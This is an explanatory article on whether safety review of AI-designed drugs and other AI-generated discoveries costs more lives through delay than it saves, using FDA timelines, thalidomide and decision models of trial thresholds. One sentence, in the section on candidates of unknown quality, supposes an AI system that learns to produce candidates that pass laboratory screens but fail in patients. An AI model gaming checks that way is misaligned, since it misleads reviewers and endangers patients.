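# Lives Lost to Slow Safety Review of AI-Generated Scientific Discoveries

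## The two ways a safety review can cost lives

A safety review is a check that a new product or scientific claim has to pass before people rely on it. For medicines, the check consists mostly of trials in human volunteers, after which a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the maker may sell the drug. Review keeps useless and dangerous drugs away from patients. It also takes years, during which some people die of diseases that a drug under review would have treated. Critics of the FDA have pressed this point for decades. AI has made it more urgent, because AI systems now produce proofs, hypotheses and candidate drugs faster than anyone can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls this mismatch a "validation bottleneck".

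Suppose an AI system designs a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, and the early results are good. A reviewer can let doctors prescribe the drug now or ask for two more years of trials first. Insilico Medicine (2026) has already developed a drug for such a disease with generative AI, and announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a phase III trial, the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval.

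Suppose the drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if it works, and its side effects would cause 200 deaths a year if it does not. These numbers are invented to illustrate the possible outcomes.

| Decision | The drug works | The drug does not work, or does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | Correct approval: 1,000 fewer deaths each year from the start | False approval: 200 deaths each year until someone withdraws the drug |
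| Refuse for good | False rejection: 1,000 deaths each year, with no end date | Correct refusal |
| Test for two years, then decide correctly | Delay cost: 2,000 deaths, and none after release | Correct refusal, with harm only to trial volunteers |

Statisticians call a false approval a Type I error and a false rejection a Type II error. The top two rows show the standard four outcomes, two correct and two wrong, which leave out delay. A reviewer who waits two years and then approves a working drug has made no error by the standard table, even though 2,000 people died whom the drug would have saved. Those deaths stop once the drug is released, but after a false rejection another 1,000 people die each year until somebody reopens the file.

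The distinction matters because a reform can reduce one loss and not the other. Running the same trials in half the time would halve the loss from delay without changing which drugs pass. Lowering the standard of proof would get some working drugs approved that would otherwise be rejected, but it would also let more bad ones through. There is also a loss that reviewers never see. As the critics' essay *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* points out, testing costs money, so companies never develop some drugs that would have helped.

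### What AI systems produce, and who checks it

Verification means any procedure that tests whether an output is correct or safe, and its difficulty varies greatly between kinds of output. Proofs are the easiest to verify because an AI system can write them in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step and gives an unambiguous result. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose still needs a reader, and Thang Luong, who led work on Google DeepMind's proof-writing system Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as results pile up faster than mathematicians can review them. Lives seldom depend directly on a theorem, so slow checking in mathematics does little harm to people's health.

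A hypothesis about nature has to be tested in a laboratory. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked the team's own unpublished answer first. Penadés could recognise the answer at once only because his team had already done the experiments. A team that hadn't would have needed years of laboratory work to test the five plausible explanations.

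Candidate drugs need the longest checking. Gary Peltz at Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Two of its three picks blocked scarring in tests on live human liver cells, while neither of Peltz's own two picks showed any benefit. But a drug that works on cells in a dish may still fail in patients, and one good result is little evidence of how often such picks are right.

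The fourth kind of output is an analysis, such as a computer prediction of how the body will absorb a drug. When a company includes one in an application, the regulator has to judge it. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a seven-step procedure for doing so. The draft explicitly excludes the use of AI in drug discovery, so it adds no step for a molecule merely because an AI system designed it. Such a molecule still has to pass human trials like any other, and those trials, rather than any review aimed at AI, account for most of the wait.

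The FDA had not fully approved any AI-designed or AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval, zasocitinib, awaits a decision in early 2027, but whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. For now, evidence about what happens after release must therefore come from ordinary drugs.

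### From first human trial to approval

A drug reaches the US market after three phases of trials and a review of the finished application. The table combines the FDA's general description of the phases, as AIAIAI.FYI reports it, with durations for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Stage | Participants | Main question | Typical length | Share of drugs that move on |
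|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | About 70% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | About 33% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat the alternative? | 3.3 years | 25% to 30% |
| FDA review | None | Does the application prove the case? | 1.3 years | — |

That makes 10.5 years, of which the review takes about an eighth. Other estimates are shorter. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) examined 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 and found a median of 8.3 years from first human trial to approval. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) reports on a *JAMA Health Forum* study by Hediger and colleagues of 519 drugs that won US approval between 2014 and 2024.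 The median there was 9.3 years, but that included the time until a Medicare drug plan covered the drug. That study, too, found that the trials took up the largest share of the time.

Review time, the months a regulator spends on a finished application, is much shorter. Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Review times for new drugs and submission delays*, put the FDA's median at 9.6 months for drugs from 2014 to 2018. By 2024 it had risen to 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Subtracting this from Brown's 8.3 years leaves more than seven years for the trials. If the FDA decided every application overnight, the typical drug would arrive less than a year sooner.

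Some reviews do take much longer than the medians. Preliminary FDA figures show that 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024 won approval in the first round. The rest face another round or are abandoned, and Brown and colleagues estimated that failing to win approval in the first round adds 829 days to the review. Even a few months are valuable to companies, which have paid $100 million or more for a voucher that cuts the FDA's target review time from ten months to six, or nearly $1 million a day.

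Review used to account for far more of the delay. A *JAMA* study by Jonathan Darrow and colleagues, described in MDedge's *Expedited review programs not shortening drug development*, found that FDA approval times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one, while clinical development did not get shorter. Faster review has therefore already achieved much of the possible time savings.

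Shortening the trials themselves means accepting less evidence, or a different kind. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as longer life. Some drugs qualify on an intermediate outcome instead. The company must then show the real benefit in a confirmatory trial. The lung cancer drug osimertinib entered human testing in March 2013, won accelerated approval in November 2015, and won full approval in March 2017. Across their sample, Brown and colleagues associated this route with a saving of three years, with a plausible range of one and a half to four and a half years.

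Hediger and colleagues' figures are weak evidence that accelerated approval has stopped saving time, because they group it with milder help such as priority review and, unlike Brown's, do not hold other features of the drugs constant. *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that US drugs with at least one form of expedited treatment took 8.93 years in 2014 to 2017, against 9.17 for standard drugs. In 2021 to 2024, they took 9.35 years, against 9.22. A rule change in February 2026 may have a bigger effect, since the FDA now requires one trial by default instead of two. None of these figures yet include drugs that began testing under that rule.

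Patients outside the US often face a further wait, the drug lag, which is how much later a drug reaches one country than another. Among the 241 drugs that Papanicolas and colleagues tracked through five agencies, most of the lag came from companies applying late. Median review times ranged from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 in the European Union, while delays in applying ranged from none in the US to 18.5 months in Australia, where almost half the submission dates were missing. Because every drug in the sample had won approval from the US or European agency, the study provides evidence about delay but almost none about false rejection.

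### Units for weighing the losses

Counting deaths treats a death at 30 and a death at 85 as the same loss. Health economists therefore often count life-years. A life-year is one year of life for one person. If each of the 2,000 people who died during the two-year test would have lived four years longer with the drug, the delay caused the loss of 8,000 life-years.

To compare health with money, economists put a price on small risks. In another made-up example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That amount is their value of a statistical life. Other economists price years of life directly. A calculation on the economics website Econlib uses $100,000 per life-year, which would value the 8,000 life-years at $800 million.

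Neither unit is enough to decide whether to release a drug without a prior probability, the estimated chance, before the test in question, that a candidate works. The pass rates for the three phases give a rough estimate. Multiplied together, they imply that about 6 of every 100 drugs entering phase I will get through phase III. For a drug that has reached phase III, the figure is 25% or a little more. Pass rates are an imperfect measure because companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, but the difference between 6% and 25% is large enough to reverse the decision in the lung-disease case. At 6%, releasing the drug now would on average save 60 lives a year (6% of 1,000) and cause 188 deaths (94% of 200). At 25%, it would save 250 lives and cause 150 deaths. Whether AI-designed drugs deserve a higher prior than others depends on their test records.

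A trial's result raises or lowers the prior probability that a candidate works, by an amount that depends on the trial's size and power. Size is the chance that the trial passes a candidate that does not work, and power is the chance that it passes one that does. If 100 candidates, 6 of which work, each go through a trial with a size of 2.5% and a power of 80%, about five good drugs and two bad ones pass. Even a strict test passes a fair number of ineffective drugs when most of the candidates don't work.

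### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

US patients now have to wait when a drug's safety review is slow. Under the 1938 drug law, however, a company that had submitted evidence of safety could start selling its drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. When the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey joined the agency in 1960, seven full-time and four part-time staff reviewed all applications, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). One of her first was for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries, which the William S. Merrell Company wanted to market as Kevadon.

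Merrell had not shown that the drug was safe, so at the end of the 60 days Kelsey asked for better evidence, though she did not necessarily think the drug was dangerous. She kept asking under constant pressure from the company. About a year later, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies. The US escaped most of the harm, but Merrell had given the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 births of deformed infants in the US linked to it.

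Kelsey's refusal is the best-known correct refusal in the history of drug regulation. It is unusually easy to weigh in hindsight because the drug was a sedative, and few if any people could have died without it. The choice would have been much harder for a cancer drug with equally thin evidence.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings in 1959 out of concern over drug prices and misleading advertising, and thalidomide revived the stalled effort. The public had been alarmed by a safety failure, but the law went well beyond safety. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug worked, with evidence from adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, and had to obtain the informed consent of the people in them. The FDA had to review the drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938, and it gained powers over factories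 and prescription drug advertising.

A procedural clause may be the part of the 1962 law that most affected delay. It gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a drug and barred sales until the agency approved it. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the reviewer took too long, but now a slow review kept it off the market. Economists soon began measuring the losses caused by this change.

### The invisible graveyard

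The critics' central claim is that regulators have more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a useful one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay hostile to the agency, describes a hypothetical boy made ill by a new drug. Television crews film him in his hospital bed, and Congress wants to know who approved the drug. If the boy instead dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents will probably never learn that the drug existed. The essay adds that a mistaken approval tends to get corrected, because bad outcomes prompt complaints and a withdrawal, while nothing comparable brings back a rejected drug.

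The essay's best evidence comes from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. Miller's team was ready to approve recombinant human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. By Miller's account, a supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign for fear of how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. This is one man's recollection from a time when reviews were slower. Review times have since fallen below a year, so fear of blame cannot be the only pressure on the agency. The essay concedes that well-organised AIDS patients made the FDA face some consequences for withholding drugs.

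The economist Walter Williams made the same argument in a 2010 column, "Invisible Victims". Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3493* (2021) reprints a passage from it. The image of a graveyard was in use by August 2015, when the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that after the FDA fails to approve a good drug, "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". During the Covid-19 pandemic, Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021) that slow approval of home tests had finally made ordinary people see the graveyard.

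The phrase referred in 2015 to victims of a failure to approve, which is false rejection, but by 2021 it meant people "killed by FDA delay". The Daily Signal applies it to Americans who died of heart attacks before the FDA approved a beta blocker for them in 1981. Those deaths also count as delay, because the drug was eventually approved.

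## Theory: how much proof to demand of one product

Suppose a reviewer has to decide on a product today, with no chance of testing it further. The sensible rule is to release it when the chance that it works, times the benefit if it does, exceeds the chance that it fails, times the harm if it does. With p for the prior probability that the product works, B for the benefit and H for the harm, that is:

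p × B > (1 − p) × H

Equivalently, the reviewer should release the product whenever p is greater than H / (B + H). In the made-up lung-disease case, B is 1,000 deaths prevented a year and H is 200 deaths caused, so the break-even point is 200/1,200, or about 17%. Priors of 6% and 25% led to opposite decisions because they fall on either side of that point. The product doesn't have to be likely to work. If the side effects would kill only 20 people a year, a 2% chance would be enough.

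The rule leaves out the option of testing for longer. At a prior of 25%, releasing the lung drug now and never withdrawing it would save a net 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over ten years. Testing it for two years and then deciding correctly would save 250 lives a year on average over the remaining eight years, or 2,000. So the reviewer should wait even though the drug passes the release rule. Real trials sometimes lead to the wrong decision, and larger trials, which do so less often, take longer, so the reviewer has to choose the trial's length and pass mark together.

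In 1980, *Null results in clinical trials* called for designing trials this way. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, applied the idea to drug approval using real disease data. They objected that trials aim for roughly the same false-positive rate and power, usually 2.5% and 80%, whatever the disease. Statisticians borrowed those numbers from manufacturing, where a wrong rejection means throwing away a good batch, which does less harm than wrongly rejecting a cancer drug.

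### A model of one trial

The model has two kinds of drug. One kind works, improving the average patient's outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation. This effect is small, since the average treated patient would do better than only about 55% of untreated ones. The other kind does nothing for the disease and has side effects. The trial gives the drug to n patients and a placebo or the existing treatment to another n.

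Montazerhodjat and Lo measured losses on the scale of the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, where 0 means no loss of health and 1 means death. Mild anaemia scores 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication scores 0.519. For each condition, they added the deaths to the years people lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided by the number of people who had the condition or died of it. This gives 0.07 for "adverse effects of medical treatment", which they used as c1, the loss per patient from a false approval. They calculated c2, the loss per patient from a false rejection, in the same way for the disease itself, which gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

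The expected cost of a trial is then:

p0 × c1 × N × size + p1 × c2 × N × (1 − power) + p0 × c1 × n + p1 × γ × c2 × N × n

Here p1 is the prior probability that the drug works, p0 is the probability that it doesn't, and N is the number of patients with the disease. γ (gamma) is a penalty for delay, because each extra patient per arm makes the trial take longer while everyone with the disease waits. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it at 0.00004 of the total loss from rejecting the drug. Their inputs for pancreatic cancer (a 50% prior, 22,670 patients and a trial of 1,027 per arm) give the amounts below.

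| Term | What it counts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| p0 × c1 × N × size | Side effects after a false approval | 221 |
| p1 × c2 × N × (1 − power) | Illness and death after a false rejection | 100 |
| p0 × c1 × n | Side effects in trial volunteers given a useless drug | 36 |
| p1 × γ × c2 × N × n | Delay while a working drug is on trial | 331 |

Delay is the largest item, at almost half of the total of about 690. The total would be about 790 if the drug were approved without a trial and about 8,050 if it were refused outright. Running the trial is therefore only slightly better than approving the drug without one.

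That makes the delay penalty important, but Montazerhodjat and Lo do not derive it. If it were a third higher, approving the drug untested would minimize the loss. The penalty may be too low. For a trial of 1,027 patients per arm, it is 4% of the loss from rejecting the drug for good. A typical phase III trial lasts 3.3 years, so 4% would fit a drug that stayed useful for about 80 years, and few drugs do. The formula also counts only delay that grows with enrolment, and leaves out fixed delays such as the time to set up a trial.

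### Where to put the pass mark

The trial produces a single score, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes divided by its standard error. Useless drugs score around 0 and working drugs around d, where

d = (1/8) × √(n/2)

A larger trial moves the two groups of scores further apart. Raising the pass mark keeps out more useless drugs and also more good ones. The expected cost is lowest where the next small increase would add as much loss of one kind as it removes of the other, which happens at

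pass mark = d/2 − ln(C)/d, with C = (p1 × c2) / (p0 × c1)

C is the expected loss from refusing the drug divided by the expected loss from releasing it. When the two losses are equal, C is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pass mark is halfway between the average test results of useless and working drugs. For pancreatic cancer, with a 50% prior probability that the drug works, C is about 10. This lowers the pass mark from 1.42 to about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96.

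This is the release rule applied after the trial instead of before it. A drug that scores exactly at the pass mark has the chance of working at which expected benefit equals expected harm. For pancreatic cancer that chance is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or 9%, and the optimal policy approves any drug with a better chance.

Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the best trial for 25 leading causes of death. These are some of them:

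| Disease | Severity (c2) | US patients | Patients per arm | Optimal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 22,670 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,370 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 289,870 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 1.2 million | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 2,414 | 1.2% |

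The optimal size depends mostly on how severe the disease is. Once a disease has more than 200,000 patients, a larger number hardly changes it. Power is above 95% for all 25 diseases, because rejecting a good drug for any of them would do so much harm.

Tabarrok, writing for FEE, took the results to mean that the FDA is "far too conservative". But the pancreatic cancer figure is the most extreme of the 25. The median is 4.5%, and the usual 2.5% is too lenient for five of the diseases. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), changed little but gives ranges instead of single figures: 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

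In one respect, the comparison with 2.5% understates how strict the FDA was in 2015. The agency normally wanted two successful trials, so a drug had to "be lucky twice", as its leaders put it in a passage quoted by BioPharma Dive. A useless drug would pass two independent trials at 2.5% each only once in 1,600 attempts. The FDA's move to one trial by default would raise that chance fortyfold if the trial were the only evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the trial must come with confirmatory evidence, so the real increase is smaller.

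### The 50% prior

All 25 results assume that a drug entering the trial has a 50% chance of working. Montazerhodjat and Lo defend this by appealing to equipoise, the ethical principle that doctors should assign patients to treatments at random only when they are genuinely uncertain which is better. But experts can be uncertain about a drug and still think it will probably fail, as most drugs do.

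The authors acknowledge that the prior matters, noting that at 60% the optimal test size for pancreatic cancer would be 51.2%, so just over half of all useless drugs would pass. They don't mention that, for any prior above about 55%, running no trial would have a lower cost under their own formula.

They give no example with a lower prior, though a lower prior would be more realistic than a higher one. The table shows the effect of lowering the prior for pancreatic cancer. All its figures except those in the first row were newly calculated from their formulas and printed inputs. The second row differs slightly from the first because those inputs are rounded.

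| Prior | Optimal size | Patients per arm | Power | Approved drugs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (published) | 27.9% | 1,027 | 98.8% | 78% |
| 50% (recalculated) | 26.8% | 1,050 | 98.7% | 79% |
| 25% | 8.7% | 1,510 | 98.1% | 79% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 1,670 | 96.7% | 74% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1,610 | 94.5% | 66% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1,000 | 72% | 35% |

At a prior of 25%, roughly the pass rate of drugs that reach phase III, the optimal size is less than a third of the published figure. At 5% it is almost exactly the conventional 2.5%. So pancreatic cancer, the most famous example of the FDA's excessive caution, is no longer an example if only one drug in twenty works. It is also the most favourable case. At a prior of 10%, it is the only one of the 25 diseases whose optimum stays clearly above 2.5%, and the optimum for prostate cancer falls from 1.2% to about 0.13%.

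As the prior probability that a drug works falls, the best trial at first gets longer, because delay matters less when the drug probably doesn't work. As the probability falls further, the best trial gets shorter again. At 1%, so few drugs work that the best policy is a short trial that misses more than a quarter of the ones that do. Below about 0.8%, the best policy is to reject the drug without a trial.

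The delay charge matters much less at these lower priors. Doubling it raises the optimal size only from 3.8% to 5.6% at a prior of 10%, whereas at a prior of 50% it would make it optimal to run no trial.

So nobody can tell from the severity of a disease alone whether the FDA has the right threshold. A critic who says that 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer is implicitly making a claim about how many candidate drugs work. For a trial with 90% power, the usual 2.5% threshold is right for pancreatic cancer if about 3% of candidate drugs work.

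### Candidates of unknown quality

For a new AI system that proposes drugs, nobody may know the prior probability that a candidate works. In the model, setting it at 50% because the candidate either works or doesn't is a very strong assumption in favour of release. If the true figure were 10% and a regulator used the 27.9% threshold anyway, only 28% of the approved drugs would work.

When the prior is uncertain, a reviewer judging a single candidate needs only its average, because the expected loss for any given trial changes linearly with the prior. A reviewer who thinks it equally likely that 1% or 25% of a system's candidates work should use 13%, which gives an optimal test size of about 4.6% for pancreatic cancer. When the same system produces a long series of candidates, the results of the early ones should change the prior for the later ones, so this argument depends heavily on the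 measured success rates of AI-designed drugs.

A cheap early check can also be worth more than a more lenient trial. Suppose 1% of a system's candidates work, and a laboratory test passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. About 8% of the candidates that pass will work. That is enough to justify a large trial with a threshold near the conventional one, whereas the untested candidates barely justified any trial. The calculation fails if the system has learned to produce candidates that pass the laboratory test but don't work in patients.

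### Harm, benefit and drugs that half work

The figure for harm is crude. Montazerhodjat and Lo use 0.07 for every drug, from a toxic chemotherapy to a mild pill, and they take it from an average over all medical treatment in the US. Most of that treatment had already passed some kind of review, so an unreviewed drug could well be more harmful. In the other direction, they assume that every useless drug has side effects, which they call a worst case. They suggest replacing the average with data from a drug's own earlier trials. That seems right, and those data exist by phase III.

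The figure for benefit has a bigger problem, and correcting it weakens the critics' case. The model counts the entire burden of the disease as the loss from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone. But the "working" drug in the model improves outcomes by an eighth of a standard deviation, and few cancer drugs remove the whole burden of a cancer. If a working drug removed a fifth of it, the optimal size for pancreatic cancer would fall from 27.9% to about 5.7%, even with the 50% prior.

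The model also assumes that a drug either works or doesn't. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, objects to treating drugs this way in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*. Effects vary between people and over time, and even the average effect can be large or small. The model's optimal trial for pancreatic cancer would pass about 80% of drugs with half the assumed effect, while a conventional trial with 90% power would pass about 37% of them. Whether the extra approvals are a gain depends on side effects and price, and the model doesn't account for such drugs. Drugs that make the measured outcome worse are less of a worry, because one that did as much harm as a working drug does good would pass the optimal trial about three times in 10,000.

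Montazerhodjat and Lo reply that their framework can use a finer set of outcomes and weight each one separately. This is true, and it would also let the weights differ between patients. Tabarrok makes the related complaint that a single threshold is wrong for people who are severely disabled by a disease that is mild on average. The weights could also come from patients' stated preferences about risk. But each refinement adds numbers that somebody has to estimate and defend.

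In practice, the FDA doesn't apply one standard of proof to every drug. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the agency accepts a greater risk that a drug is ineffective when patients have run out of other treatments. But this makes the rules seem to differ from case to case, and the agency has trouble explaining its decisions. An explicit model would at least let people see the differences.

### Companies respond to the threshold

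Tabarrok mainly objects that the model treats the supply of drugs as fixed, although companies develop fewer drugs when trials cost more. On this view, a false rejection leads to deaths in two ways, because patients go without the drug and companies have less reason to develop new ones. Even a false approval has a benefit, because the revenue helps pay for research, much as a subsidy would.

Tabarrok also complains that the model ends with a single decision, and so ignores the critics' point that mistaken approvals tend to get corrected. Lowering the harm assigned to a false approval would account for this. If withdrawals and warnings cut that harm in half, the optimal size for pancreatic cancer at a 10% prior would rise from 3.8% to about 6%. This matters, but much less than whether the prior is 10% or 50%. Halving the harm also assumes that the corrections happen reasonably quickly.

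A lenient threshold increases the supply of worthless candidates as well as good ones. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates and colleagues, 2022), which sets out a theory of such incentives, puts the total cost of phase III at $50 million. A company that knows its drug is a placebo will gain on average from testing it if the chance of passing times the profit from approval exceeds that cost. If approval takes one trial at a 2.5% threshold, the profit would have to be more than $2 billion. With two such trials, it would have to exceed $80 billion, which no placebo would earn. At a threshold of 27.9%, $180 million is enough.

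Few companies set out to sell placebos, but the same arithmetic applies to candidates that a company merely thinks are weak. If approval is worth $1 billion and the trial has a size of 2.5% and a power of 90%, testing pays only for candidates with at least a 3% chance of working. If the size is 27.9%, testing pays for every candidate. Companies would then have no financial reason to hold back their weakest candidates, so the average candidate would be less likely to work. The 27.9% threshold was optimal only on the assumption that half of the candidates work, and adopting it could make that assumption false.

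Later work models the company's choice explicitly. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the company knows how good its drug is and decides whether to apply, and the regulator picks the threshold with that decision in mind. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) finds that the quality of approved drugs depends on both the threshold and how much risk companies will tolerate.

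A lenient threshold therefore draws in both good and worthless candidates, and theory alone can't show which effect is larger. Generative AI plausibly strengthens the effect on worthless ones, because it makes candidates cheap to produce and leaves the cost of the trial as the main deterrent to submitting a poor one. Where submitting takes almost no money or effort, as when someone sends a journal a proof in ordinary prose, that deterrent is missing, and a low standard would bring in a large amount of weak work whatever the benefit of the good results. Requiring a submission fee or a computer-checkable proof would restore some of the deterrent.

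### The FDA's draft Bayesian guidance

To use a model like this, a regulator must be allowed to count evidence from before the trial and to let the pass mark depend on what is at stake. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a January draft, would allow both in principle. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior with the trial's data to give a posterior probability, the updated chance that the drug has a given effect. The draft isn't binding, and companies may propose other methods.

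The usual success criterion in the draft has the form Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the drug's true effect (not the d of the earlier formula), a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is how sure the FDA needs to be. The draft describes three ways to choose a and c.

The most conservative option is to set c so that a useless drug still passes only 2.5% of the time. Viele (2026), a statistician at the trial-design firm Berry Consultants, writes in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* that most Bayesian trials at the FDA have worked this way so far. This option gives up most of the advantage of having a prior. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* explains that strict control of false approvals generally rules out any gain in power from outside evidence. This is because the 2.5% limit has to hold even if the favourable prior is completely wrong,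 so the prior can't reduce the proof required from the trial.

A company can instead agree with the FDA to take the posterior probability at face value. If the probability that the drug works is 98%, there is a 2% chance that it is ineffective, and the question is whether 2% is small enough in the circumstances. The FDA has already accepted a similar use of earlier evidence. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a recurring bowel infection, after a phase III analysis that formally incorporated data from a phase II trial.

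The third option is closest to Montazerhodjat and Lo's approach. The FDA would assign one loss to approving an ineffective drug and another to rejecting an effective one, then choose the criteria that "minimize the expected loss". It could take into account how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. In the two-effect model, the lowest acceptable chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 9%, compared with 98% in the draft's own illustration.

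The FDA is unlikely to approve drugs at 9% soon. Witold Więcek (2026), in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, calls the passage on losses "very nice" but notes that it is only one generic paragraph, and doubts that anyone could confidently build a trial on it. Viele thinks the calculations are easy once the FDA and the company agree on a prior and on how to weigh benefits against risks. Reaching that agreement is harder. Two companies with similar drugs could face different priors if they had different reviewers, and a reviewer who leaves halfway through a trial may be replaced by a more sceptical one.

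The draft sets stricter requirements for favourable priors than for neutral ones. Companies have to specify the prior in advance and justify it, and the FDA notes that they have mostly proposed informative priors for children's medicines and rare diseases. Other uses are possible case by case. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and Kopp-Schneider (2020) warn in *A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design* that if new data conflict with the earlier evidence behind a favourable prior, the trial's error rates can get much worse.

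The draft also describes sceptical priors, which count against very large effects. The FDA's example is a drug closely related to others that have repeatedly failed. Such priors have not been standard practice, but they would suit candidates from an AI system with a poor record. A good record might one day support a favourable prior for a system's next candidate.

Statisticians disagree about who should choose the prior. In a *JAMA* comment that Gelman discusses, Scott Evans and three other statisticians fear a loss of objectivity if companies bring their own priors. Gelman answers that companies already choose the statistical model and the effect size they plan for, and that a prior is acceptable if the company states it openly and reviewers can see how much difference it makes. One reader of Gelman's essay still called it a conflict of interest for a company to choose a prior for its own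 drug.

Montazerhodjat and Lo suggested that the FDA is better placed to estimate how often drugs of a given type work, because it sees confidential results from the whole industry, including failures that companies don't publish. This is especially true for AI-designed drugs, since the FDA could eventually compare the records of every company's system, while each company knows the record of its own.

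## Theory: how long to keep checking, and in what order

Montazerhodjat and Lo model the choice of a single trial, followed by a single decision. In practice, a reviewer can often keep checking. Further checking helps only if the result could change the decision. If the reviewer would release the product whatever the next test showed, the test only adds delay. Economists call the expected gain from deciding with better information the value of information. Another month of checking is worthwhile when that gain exceeds the harm from the month's delay.

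The made-up lung drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year if it works and causes 200 if it does not. Suppose it has a 25% chance of working and would stay in use for ten years, even if it were bad. Another month of checking would lead to about 8 more deaths on average, a twelfth of the 100 a year that immediate release would prevent. But the drug has a 75% chance of being bad, and finding that out would prevent almost 2,000 deaths. The extra month is therefore worthwhile if it has at least a 0.6% chance of exposing a bad drug, provided it never leads reviewers to reject a good one.

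| Chance that the drug works | Net lives saved per year by releasing now | Chance of exposing a bad drug that makes one more month worthwhile | Longest worthwhile wait for a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 0.6% | 6 years |
| 50% | 400 | 3.4% | 2 years |
| 80% | 760 | 16% | 6 months |

A reviewer should therefore stop early when the evidence is already good, or so bad that no likely result would justify approving the drug. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model of this form by McCardle. A firm adopts a new technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it below a lower one, and pays for more information in between. The thresholds converge as the firm learns more, so it eventually stops gathering information.

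A fast, rough test can be worth more than a slow, accurate one. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two invented toxicity tests for a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. One costs $5,000 and takes a year. The other costs $5 million, takes five years and leaves much less uncertainty. The regulator acts only when it is 95% sure that the risk exceeds a target. If both tests gave instant results, the accurate one would be worth $36.7 billion and the rough one $31.4 billion. With the delay included, the accurate test is worth $23.1 billion and the rough one $28.9 billion.

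The chemical is already in use, so delay leaves people exposed to a possible poison, whereas with a drug it leaves them untreated, but the calculation is the same. But when the regulator started with some toxicity data, the slow test was worth more than the rough one even after accounting for the delay, presumably because a rough result added little to what the regulator already knew.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has applied the framework to a real choice between a five-day animal study that measures gene activity and the traditional two-year rodent study. Its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* reports that the short study was the better choice in most of the scenarios. The agency was evaluating its own product, but it also reports that the two methods usually give similar safe doses.

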